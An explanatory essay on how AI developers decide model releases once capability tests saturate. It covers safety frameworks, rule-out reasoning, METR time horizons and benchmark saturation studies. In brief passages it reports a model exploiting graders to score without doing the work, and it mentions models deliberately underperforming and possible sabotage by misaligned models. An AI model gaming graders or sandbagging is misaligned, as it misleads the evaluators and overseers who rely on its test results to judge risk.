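# Deciding whether to release an AI model whose capabilities the available tests can no longer measure

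## How test results came to govern the release of AI models

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind train a new AI model every few months and have to decide who may use it. Before releasing a model, they test it for abilities that could do great harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. A model without these abilities can be released with ordinary protections, but one that has or might have them needs stronger protections or fewer users, and sometimes the company withholds it. Companies have based these decisions on test scores since 2023, at first only because their own policies required it. Since early 2026, the strongest models have scored close to the maximum on many of the tests, and those scores give little idea of how much more the models could do.

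A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers. Cybench, for instance, is a set of hacking puzzles, and a model's score is the share it solves. People mostly use benchmarks to compare models, and an average score is enough for that. Safety testers want to know whether anyone could get the model to do a particular dangerous thing, so their results depend a good deal on how hard they try to make it do so.

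Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability through better prompts, tools and repeated attempts. For Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, Anthropic's testers supplied search and research tools, rewrote their prompts after studying failures, and ran a "helpful-only" version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. The model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the highest score that any version reached. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted in its policy log (Anthropic, 2026) that some of its tests had lacked basics such as letting the model reason step by step, though it thought the resulting risk was low.

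A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Safeguards are filters that block dangerous requests, limits on who gets access, and security against theft of the model's weights. The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and a thief who had them could run the model without any filters.

### From a named threat to a release decision

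A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies had such a policy. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it, although Stelling and colleagues found it unclear what would count as a violation. In the European Union, companies that sign the Code of Practice under the AI Act must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

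A framework starts with a threat, for example that a person with modest training uses a model to make a known pathogen and kills a great many people. The developer turns this into a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become compulsory. Anthropic sets that threshold at the ability to "significantly help" people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to obtain and use such a weapon. The developer then tests the model. If the tests show that the model is below the threshold, the developer may release it without the stronger safeguards. Otherwise, the developer must add them before release.

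Stelling and colleagues describe this as an "if-then" relationship. They recommend that thresholds include a safety margin, since dangerous abilities can arrive unexpectedly, and that a developer that cannot build the required safeguards stop until it can. The margin has proved hard to set. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer, meaning that a model should still be safe after much further scaling. The company dropped the number in 2024 because it could not confidently predict how large the buffer should be.

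A developer can argue that a model is safe enough because it is unable to do the harm in question, because safeguards would prevent that harm, or because the model is unlikely to attempt it. Inability is by far the easiest of these to argue while models are weak, since the developer does not have to show that a filter will withstand every attacker or that a model's good conduct will last. It is also the only one of the three arguments that depends entirely on capability tests.

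### Ruling a capability out, and ruling it in

To argue that a model can't do something dangerous, a developer needs an upper bound on its abilities. Ordinary test scores give only a lower bound, because a model that fails a task might have solved it with a better prompt. Average scores hide even more, because a model with a middling average may be excellent at the tasks that matter to an attacker.

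A rule-out test measures an ability that is easier than carrying out the real threat but necessary for it. Anthropic's Mythos Preview system card applies this reasoning to biology: to guide a novice to a known weapon, a model must at least be able to pull together the published science as well as a typical expert. A model that can't do this after serious elicitation is below the threshold, but one that can may still lack everything else the job requires. To rule a capability in, testers need a task close enough to the real threat that success would demonstrate the capability, and such tasks are slow, expensive and sometimes too dangerous to run.

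Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new model is over the threshold. A model over the threshold would fail the rule-out test only 5 percent of the time, and a model under it would fail 40 percent of the time. If the new model fails, Bayes' rule lowers the chance that it is over the threshold to about 3 percent. If it passes, the chance rises only to about 28 percent, so a pass is weak evidence of danger. The test is useful because dangerous models almost never fail it, which makes a failure strong evidence of safety.

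A developer can be unable to rule a capability in or out. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it could not "rule out" that a model called Astra had the highest level of hacking ability in its framework. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet that level.

### What three developers count as a threshold, and as evidence

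Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and a higher one for new kinds. The third covers misaligned models, which might act against their developers' intentions, when people rely on them so heavily that sabotage could be catastrophic. The fourth concerns the automation of research. Hacking has no threshold of its own. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release, largely because of its hacking skills, it noted that the policy had not required this.

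Anthropic asks for an argument, based on whatever evidence is available, about whether a model has crossed a threshold. It does not name specific tests that decide the question. The evidence includes automated tests, attempts by outside experts to get dangerous help from the model, and uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgment.

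The research threshold is the hardest of the four to define. For now Anthropic applies it only to the automation of AI research, and it can be crossed in two ways. The first is for the company's models to be able to "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research ..." at a cost within a factor of five. The second is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three conditions. Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities", compared with both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. The faster pace must also plausibly be "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering", and not just to a bigger staff or more computing power. Finally, the continuing trend must seem "likely to lead to even greater acceleration".

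Because progress in AI compounds, doubling its rate squares the yearly gain rather than doubling it. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold improvement overall. At double the rate, a year would bring two ninefold improvements, which multiply to 81-fold.

No benchmark question would settle whether this threshold has been crossed. Anthropic has also had trouble defining the threshold, and acknowledges in its change log that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". In April 2026 the company clarified that it meant the pace of capabilities progress, not researchers' productivity, because doubling the input does not necessarily double progress. In July it excluded the case in which AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress stays flat because other sources of progress are declining.

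According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing of 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on anything it had observed in current models. The system card for its newest model, dated one day earlier, put that model below the threshold but described the assessment as uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had meanwhile reviewed Anthropic's non-public data on its July models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

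The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with two thresholds for each. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a "High" capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" capability as one that could open unprecedented new routes. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws across many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a single high-level goal. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that High capabilities require safeguards before deployment and Critical ones require them during development. Management makes the decisions after an internal advisory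 group gives its recommendations.

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is measurable and meets certain other conditions. Dangers the company lacks good tests for, such as a model that deliberately underperforms, go into a separate class for research. This is a reasonable way to keep the policy concrete, but it makes the policy depend on measurement. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the framework gives no details of the capability tests and leaves the response to Critical capabilities for later. In the Astra case, OpenAI relied on internal evaluations and expert assessments. By then it was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

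The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has much the same structure. The company calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and runs "early warning" evaluations meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one. A model that reaches a threshold needs a written safety case before launch.

### From safety levels to an overall judgment

Anthropic's earlier policies were more mechanical. They sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and for each threat the company had to determine whether a new model required the next level up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company had also promised to pause if it could not put those measures in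 place in time. A yes-or-no rule depends heavily on the test used to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, so Anthropic's system cards of the period discussed whether a given test could rule a threshold out or in.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold then in force for automating entry-level AI research. But it added that confidently ruling out this capability was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, so it did not rely on the determination alone.

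Two weeks later Anthropic (2026) announced version 3 of the policy. The company must still address whether its models have crossed each threshold, but the main product is now an overall assessment, which appears in a risk report every three to six months. The report covers all publicly deployed models and some internal ones. In it, Anthropic weighs capabilities and safeguards together and must explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic had found it "overly rigid" to list in advance the controls that future capabilities would need, and it could no longer specify in detail which tests would be decisive. It also gave a reason unrelated to testing, arguing that a developer that paused alone might leave the field to less careful ones. Anthropic therefore turned the stricter safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" on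 its own.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows the difference. Its case on misaligned models consists of eight claims. The first, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, is an inability argument. Most of the others concern how likely the models are to misbehave and whether safeguards would catch them if they did.

Relying on an overall judgment is a sensible response to weak tests, because it can draw on evidence that a binary threshold excluded. It is also convenient for the company, because it gives outsiders less to hold the company to. Stelling and colleagues had complained about discretion even before the rewrite. They graded frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and found a median score of 18 percent. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 percent. In exchange for the added discretion, Version 3 requires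 outside review in some cases. Once Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the AI research automation threshold, any risk report that covers the model and withholds important information must go to an outside reviewer, who sees a nearly complete text and publishes a verdict.

### When the test step returns no information

Under all of these policies, loose or strict, somebody tests the model and learns something from the result. Suppose, using the same invented numbers, that models have improved so much that harmless and dangerous ones alike pass the rule-out test every time. If the developer thought before testing that there was a 20 percent chance the model was dangerous, the chance is still 20 percent after the model passes. The developer cannot use that result to argue that the model lacks the dangerous capability. It also hasn't learned that the model is dangerous, because the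 test tasks were always easier than carrying out the threat.

A developer can assume that a model it cannot measure has crossed a capability threshold and apply the safeguards anyway. This is workable for known biological weapons because the filters already exist. Anthropic applied them to Mythos Preview while saying that it was hard to be confident whether the model had crossed the threshold. At higher thresholds, a developer that makes this assumption may be committing itself to safeguards that it doesn't know how to build. Stelling and colleagues found that the measures companies offered against loss of control over a model were mostly open research directions, and Anthropic's plan for the automation threshold includes "moonshot" security projects with no guarantee of success.

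The Mythos Preview system card reports that the model reached the top of the scale on many of Anthropic's most objective tests. Anthropic could still look for acceleration in the trend of past scores, which it called "highly noisy and backward-looking", and ask its own staff what the model was good and bad at, which it called "inherently subjective".

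## How a test loses its power to rule a capability out

How much a score reveals about a model depends on how hard the tasks were for it. Designers of school exams have a formula for this, from a branch of statistics called item response theory. In a common version, the chance P that a model solves a task is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty on the same scale, and a is a slope that sets how sharply success rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. As ability rises further, the success rate climbs towards 100 percent, quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

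If a is 1 and one model is a unit more able than another, the weaker model succeeds on 50 percent of tasks at its own level and the stronger one on 73 percent. On tasks three units easier, they succeed 95 and 98 percent of the time. On a 100-task test at that easier level, the same difference in ability amounts to about three tasks, and luck typically moves the difference between the scores by two or three. About one time in six, the stronger model would score no higher than the weaker one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, a tester would need about 65 tasks at the weaker model's level, or about 570 of the easier ones.

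Test designers call a test saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that nobody can use the scores to tell them apart or to put an upper limit on their ability. Each task adds information about a model's ability in proportion to P(1 − P), where P is the model's chance of solving it, so tasks are most informative when that chance is 50 percent. A hundred tasks that a model solves half the time give an estimate of its ability with a standard error of 0.2 log-odds units. If it solves them 98 percent of the time, the standard error is about 0.7.

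The upper limit matters most for safety, and it disappears once a model passes every task. Suppose a model passes all ten of a developer's hardest tasks. A model with a true success rate of 74 percent would do this 5 percent of the time, since 0.74 to the tenth power is about 0.05. The developer can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true rate is at least 74 percent, but it could be anything from there up to 100. On the curve, this puts the model at least one unit above the tasks, but it might be two units above them or twenty. Adding more tasks of the same difficulty wouldn't create an upper limit if the model passed those too. A perfect score on 100 of them would only raise the lower limit to 97 percent, or about 3.5 units above the tasks.

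Conversely, if a model fails all ten tasks, its true success rate is below 26 percent, with the same confidence, and its ability is at least one unit below the tasks' difficulty. To argue that a model lacks a capability, a developer needs an upper bound on its ability, and only failures can provide one.

### Time horizons at the edge of the task suite

METR, the evaluator that reviewed Anthropic's research data, makes this curve easier to picture by measuring a task's difficulty as the logarithm of the time a skilled human needs to complete it. It reports a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task at which the fitted curve gives the model a 50 percent chance of success. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a skilled human two hours, not to how long the model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do much faster than people.

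The version of the suite that METR released in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a second or so and the longest about 30 hours. METR pays professionals to do the tasks, times them, and averages the times of those who succeed. If nobody has tried a task or succeeded at it, a researcher estimates the time. Each model attempts every task several times, and METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail and fits the curve. To get a 95 percent confidence interval, it repeats the fit many times on random resamples of the tasks and attempts.

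Even a well-measured time horizon is an average over tasks that vary a lot. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Anyone using a horizon to judge danger would want to know which of these groups the dangerous tasks resemble.

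As long as the suite contains plenty of tasks that a model fails, the results fix the task length at which its success rate falls to 50 percent. Otherwise the estimate of that length depends on the slope of the success curve. Suppose a model succeeds on 80 percent of 8-hour tasks and the suite has nothing longer. Its odds of success are four to one, so the log-odds must fall by ln 4, or about 1.39, to reach 50 percent. If they fall by 1 with each doubling of task length, the model reaches 50 percent after 1.39 doublings, at about 21 hours. If they fall by 0.6, it reaches 50 percent after 2.31 doublings, at about 40 hours. The same test results are compatible with both estimates, and telling them apart would require longer tasks.

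METR met this problem in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6, for which it first estimated a horizon of about 14.5 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee 2026), METR's Joel Becker says that adding or removing a single task could have changed the figure to something like 8 or 20 hours. On 3 March METR lowered the estimate to about 12 hours. Its software had penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. For the strongest models, a flatter curve reaches 50 percent success at a longer task length. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around the corrected figure. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the specific number literally.

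Adding harder tasks narrows the interval, at least for a while. METR (2026) first estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval from under 2 hours to over 20. The upper end was 4.4 times the estimate. In January METR increased the number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31, and the upper end fell to 2.3 times the estimate. For Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, the upper end was 5.5 times the estimate, a higher ratio than Opus 4.5 had before METR added the tasks.

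In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, estimating its horizon at at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. It also posted a notice that "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." The interval's upper end is lower than that for Opus 4.6, a weaker model, so neither upper end is very informative. Alexander Barry, who wrote METR's analysis of how sensitive its estimates are, has pointed out that the early version seemed notably less capable than the one Anthropic released in April. The estimate therefore doesn't describe the model that Anthropic's partners received.

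### What METR's own checks found

In the sensitivity analysis, published in March, METR recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 under other reasonable assumptions. The oddest result came when METR changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. In the original data, Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take a person a few minutes. A steep curve predicts almost certain success on these tasks, and the fitting method heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong, so the failures had produced a flatter curve.

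A similar problem had appeared with an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* noted that the model succeeded on roughly 60 percent of the tasks lasting one to two hours, yet had an estimated horizon of 59 minutes. It had solved none of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and these failures lowered the whole curve.

One remedy is to fit a single slope for all models instead of one for each. Of the variants METR tried, this one best predicted results on tasks held back from the fit. It gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over 8 hours instead of 12. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) confirmed that the shared slope works better, but questioned METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. They let results from 26 models determine the relationship, and found that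 difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and is close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Since the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, it can't show whether difficulty levels off again beyond that length. If it does, a model that masters 30-hour tasks may already be able to do much longer ones.

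The human times are also unreliable, especially for long tasks. METR had measured times for only five of the 31 tasks lasting 8 hours or more. It calculates that 80 percent of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. In noisy data the most extreme values tend to be exaggerated, so the tasks that look longest are probably shorter than they appear. Correcting for this might lower the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40 percent, though METR is very unsure how large the correction should be.

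Most of these adjustments make the strongest models look weaker, but they move the estimate within an interval that was already very wide, and METR thinks its largest source of uncertainty is which tasks happen to be in the suite. The direction also depends on the assumption. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47 percent. If the human times were systematically off by as much as one person's time usually differs from another's, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. That stability helps somewhat with forecasting, but a developer deciding about a release needs to know the model's current level of capability, because capability thresholds are set as levels.

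METR has since added much longer tasks, and on 20 November 2026 it published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. METR has therefore regained some headroom, the distance between the best current score and the highest score that is still informative. But its measurements are less precise, because most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates. If METR's estimates for the long tasks are all twice the true length, its horizons for the best models will also be about twice as long as they should be.

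The update also includes tasks that require judgment, which models still fail. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A rule-out test depends on failures like these, but METR has only a few such tasks, and people have to mark them by hand. Faisal adds that the newest Anthropic model in the comparison, Opus 5.5, was already "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

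Horizons on tidy software tasks are also a poor guide to how a model does at ordinary work. The investor Ramez Naam compared METR's trend with data that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published on their internal tasks. Faisal reports that, by Naam's estimate, models reached 80 percent success on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. A week-long horizon therefore doesn't show that a model could do a researcher's job for a week, though a developer can no longer use the old suite to argue that the model couldn't.

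### Anthropic's AI research suite

Anthropic's own rule-out tests for AI research failed in a slightly different way, because some of them have no maximum score. The tasks include making code for AI chips run faster (the kernel task), speeding up the training of a language model, and training a simulated four-legged robot to move. Anthropic set pass marks for these tasks and expressed most of them in hours of skilled human work. A 300-fold speedup on the kernel task, for example, counts as 40 hours. The table gives the results Anthropic published in April 2026.

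| Task | Pass marks and their human equivalent | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel, best speedup | 4× = 1 hour; 200× = 8 hours; 300× = 40 hours | 190×, or 427× with experimental tools | 399× |
| Time-series forecasting, error (lower is better) | below 5.3 = 40 hours | 5.8 | 4.55 |
| Language-model training, average speedup | above 4× = 4 to 8 hours | 34× | 52× |
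| Four-legged robot, highest score | above 12 = 4 hours | 21.0 | 30.9 |
| New compiler, complex tests passed | 90% = 40 hours | 65.8% | 77.2% |
| Second internal suite | 0.6 (no human equivalent) | 0.61 | 0.65 |

Mythos Preview reached the pass mark on every task except the one for the compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. It also beat Opus 4.6 on every task when both used the standard tools, so these tests could still rank the two models. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the suite "no longer provides evidence that capabilities are short of the thresholds of interest". A test can rule a capability out only if the model misses the pass mark, even when much higher scores are possible. In the language-model task the mark is a 4-fold speedup, and Mythos Preview reached 52-fold. Anthropic's scale doesn't convert such a speedup into human hours, let alone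 measure how far the model is from replacing the company's research staff. Anthropic had already stopped reporting the tests scored only from 0 to 1, because recent models all did about equally well on them.

Mythos Preview fell well short of the 90 percent mark on the compiler task, but this rules out the ability to automate AI research only if any model with that ability could pass the task. That isn't obvious, since a model could plausibly speed up AI progress a great deal through experiments and faster training code while remaining mediocre at compilers. One failed task also gives a weak upper limit, because the next model may pass it. Anthropic did not use any of the suite's results in its decision and relied mainly on its experience of working with the model every day.

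The kernel results for Opus 4.6 are a reason to be wary of using a failed test to rule a capability out. With the standard tools, the model reached a 190-fold speedup, just under the mark for 8 hours of human work. With an experimental set of tools, it reached 427-fold, well past the mark for 40 hours. A developer using only the standard tools could have reported in good faith that the model fell short of the 8-hour mark on this task. With those tools, Opus 4.6 also scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.5, which had reached 252-fold.

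### Telling a real ceiling from a false one

The obvious check for weak elicitation, as in the kernel case, is to rerun the test with different tools. When METR moved its tests to new software, it ran five models on both the old and new systems. Two, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better on the old one. The differences were modest compared with the kernel result, with o3's horizon at 94 minutes on the old system and 78 on the new one. Some causes of weak elicitation are more mundane. Anthropic discovered that its test software had been limiting every model to about 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of working memory, including models that could handle a million. When it reran the tests on Opus 4.6, its earlier conclusions stood.

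Faulty answer keys can also hold scores down. The best-known example is MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge from 2020. About 6.5 percent of its questions contain errors, so a model that answers everything correctly will still score only around 93 percent, as Lee explains. The leading models have scored between 88 and 93 percent since 2024. Someone who saw only the scores might think the models had stopped improving, when they had run out of questions whose listed answers were correct. To find such errors, testers have to check the key for questions that good models keep getting wrong. In January, METR removed 15 tasks from its suite and revised 53 others, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors, or models could easily cheat.

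Contaminated data has the opposite effect. If the questions or solutions were in a model's training data, the model may remember answers that it couldn't have worked out. Testers often check for this by comparing its results on public tasks with its results on tasks they have kept private. For most models, METR found that leaving out the public tasks changed the time horizon by only 5 to 10 percent. Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40 percent, from 12 hours to about 7.

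METR doubts that this was contamination, although it looks like it. Nearly all of the difference came from a handful of machine-learning tasks, including one that Opus 4.5 had never solved and Opus 4.6 solved every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the answers. The tasks reward patient optimisation, which Opus 4.6 is particularly good at. METR attributes the difference to the shortage of hard enough tasks, which lets a few of them swing the result. The check is worth making, but when a model scores near the top of a test, it can raise a suspicion that nobody can settle.

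A model can also score highly by exploiting the grader, which means satisfying the marking program without doing the work. Anthropic saw Mythos Preview do this in two ways it had not seen before in these tests. Anthropic threw out the attempts its checks flagged, and people reviewed every attempt that produced a top score. METR screens its runs with language models and keyword searches, and several people then look at the ones that seem suspicious.

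Errors that lower scores are more dangerous for a release decision, because a developer may release a model without the safeguards it needs. Errors that raise scores make a test seem exhausted too early, and the developer may add safeguards that the model doesn't yet require. Anthropic scored Mythos Preview only on the attempts that remained after its checks, and the scores still exceed all but one of the pass marks, so the suite really was too easy for the model.

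## How long the gaps between capability and measurement have lasted

A benchmark's useful life runs from its publication until the best models saturate it. A measurement gap begins when a test can no longer rule out a capability and ends when a replacement can. A useful life of one year does little harm if a harder test is ready, though people often quote short useful lives as if they were gaps. Even a test that lasted five years can leave a long gap if nobody has prepared a successor. The gap matters most for release decisions, because during it developers have no test that can rule out the capability.

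The useful life of a benchmark is fairly easy to date, since developers and leaderboards publish scores. There is much less evidence about how long the gaps last. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies of how researchers evaluate language models and make them safe, but chose not to reconstruct how long it took to replace each benchmark.

### How long well-known benchmarks lasted

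MMLU, the general-knowledge test with the faulty answer key, lasted about four years, from 2020 until the leading models' scores levelled off in 2024.

GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from November 2023, was a useful measure of the best models for little more than a year. It was still very hard for models in early 2024, but the best were close to the top score by early 2025. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (Mahajan and a co-author, 2026) compared the strongest models of three companies in March 2026. They scored 91.3, 94.3 and 94.4 percent on Diamond, the most widely used part of GPQA.

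The research group Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of original, very difficult mathematics problems, in November 2024, when models solved fewer than 2 percent of them. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reports that models reached 94 percent by September 2026. Todd had expected faster progress than most forecasters, but had predicted only 32 percent by the end of the year.

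Humanity's Last Exam covers many academic disciplines. When Phan and colleagues published it in January 2025, the best model scored 8 percent. Anthropic reported 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, but that model had tools such as web search, which the earlier one lacked. In a comparison by Mahajan and a co-author, tools raised three models' scores by 7 to 16 points. Models can still score higher on the exam, though errors in its answer key could put the highest achievable score below 100 percent, as similar errors do for MMLU.

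The useful lives of these tests haven't steadily shortened. FrontierMath lasted longer than GPQA, probably because it started with problems that models almost never solved, whereas GPT-4 already scored 39 percent on GPQA when that test came out. A test that is much too hard for current models stays useful longer, at least when someone can write such questions and check the answers.

### A study of sixty benchmarks

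Four famous benchmarks are a small and unrepresentative sample. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text-only benchmarks, which they took mainly from developers' own reports and from highly cited papers. For each one they calculated a saturation index, S, from the scores of the top five models:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

Here s₁ is the best score, s₅ is the fifth best, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. If all five models have the same score, R is 0 and S is 1. If the best and fifth-best scores are two standard errors apart, S falls to about 0.02. Akhtar and colleagues count an index of 0.7 or more as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached it. Fourteen of those were at 0.9 or above.

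The count depends on an unusual choice in the formula, which treats a test with n questions as if it had only √n so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. GPQA Diamond's 198 questions therefore count as about 14. When the formula is applied to the top three scores from March 2026, rather than a top five, the difference of 3.1 points has a standard error of 9.7 points and the index is 0.90, which is very high saturation. With all 198 questions, the standard error is 2.6 points and the index is 0.24, which would be low on the study's scale.

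When Akhtar and colleagues checked this using the full number of questions, the order of the benchmarks barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The study is therefore a fairly safe guide to which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but its "nearly half" figure is much less certain.

Saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks, at 54.5 percent of those more than five years old and 42.9 percent of those less than two years old, but the difference is not statistically significant. It amounts to two or three benchmarks if the age groups were about the same size. The rate for the newer benchmarks is more informative because it means that about two in five were saturated within two years of release. The rate for the older ones doesn't show when they became saturated, because the study looked at benchmarks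 at only one point in time.

Akhtar and colleagues also looked for features that protect a benchmark from saturation. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, but this is partly because more questions reduce the standard error, which lowers the index by construction. Benchmarks compiled by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. One example was ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, but by March 2026 the best model already scored 83 percent on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. Asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice made no measurable difference. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English-only ones until the researchers accounted for age, since the multilingual ones were on average 16 months newer.

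The study found that keeping test questions private did not help either, and it advises benchmark makers not to rely on secrecy. But it compared only four private benchmarks with 56 public ones, and four are too few to show much either way. The question matters because developers keep many of their dangerous-capability tests private.

The index is also an imperfect guide for release decisions because it measures whether a test can tell the top models apart, not whether it can rule a capability out. If five models all score around 40 percent, the index is high, but the models still fail many of the tasks, so the test might still rule a capability out. Akhtar and colleagues define this as stagnation, distinct from saturation, but the index doesn't separate the two. A test can also keep ranking models after it has stopped ruling anything out, as Anthropic's AI research suite did with two models.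 The number of benchmarks that can no longer rule a capability out could therefore be higher or lower than 29.

### The gaps that can be dated

METR's task suite has the best-documented gap. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al.) introduced the suite in March 2025 with 170 tasks. That November, in its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR was still extending the trend in time horizons to try to put an upper limit on the risk from models up to six months ahead. The suite lasted until December, when it had too few long tasks to bound the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5.

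METR released the enlarged suite on 29 January 2026. On 20 February it added results for Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for that winter described the suite as "now nearly saturated". The enlarged suite had been sufficient for about three weeks. The next suite arrived on 20 November. The gap was nine months if counted from 20 February, or about six and a half months if counted from 8 May, when METR formally called its longer measurements unreliable.

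The new suite closes the gap for long tasks that a program can score, but the gap is still open for work that depends on judgment. The title of Kinniment and colleagues' report on the suite says capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review, METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks that require judgment to remain difficult to establish.

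The gap in tests of AI research also began with Opus 4.6. When Anthropic decided on 10 February that the model was below its threshold, it relied on a survey of 16 of its researchers because the model had done too well on the tests. Anthropic has not closed this gap with a new test. The closest replacement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, which examined the company's actual pace of progress.

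Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR found capabilities advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, which falls within that interval. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had, so if the uncertainty ended, it was because the capability arrived.

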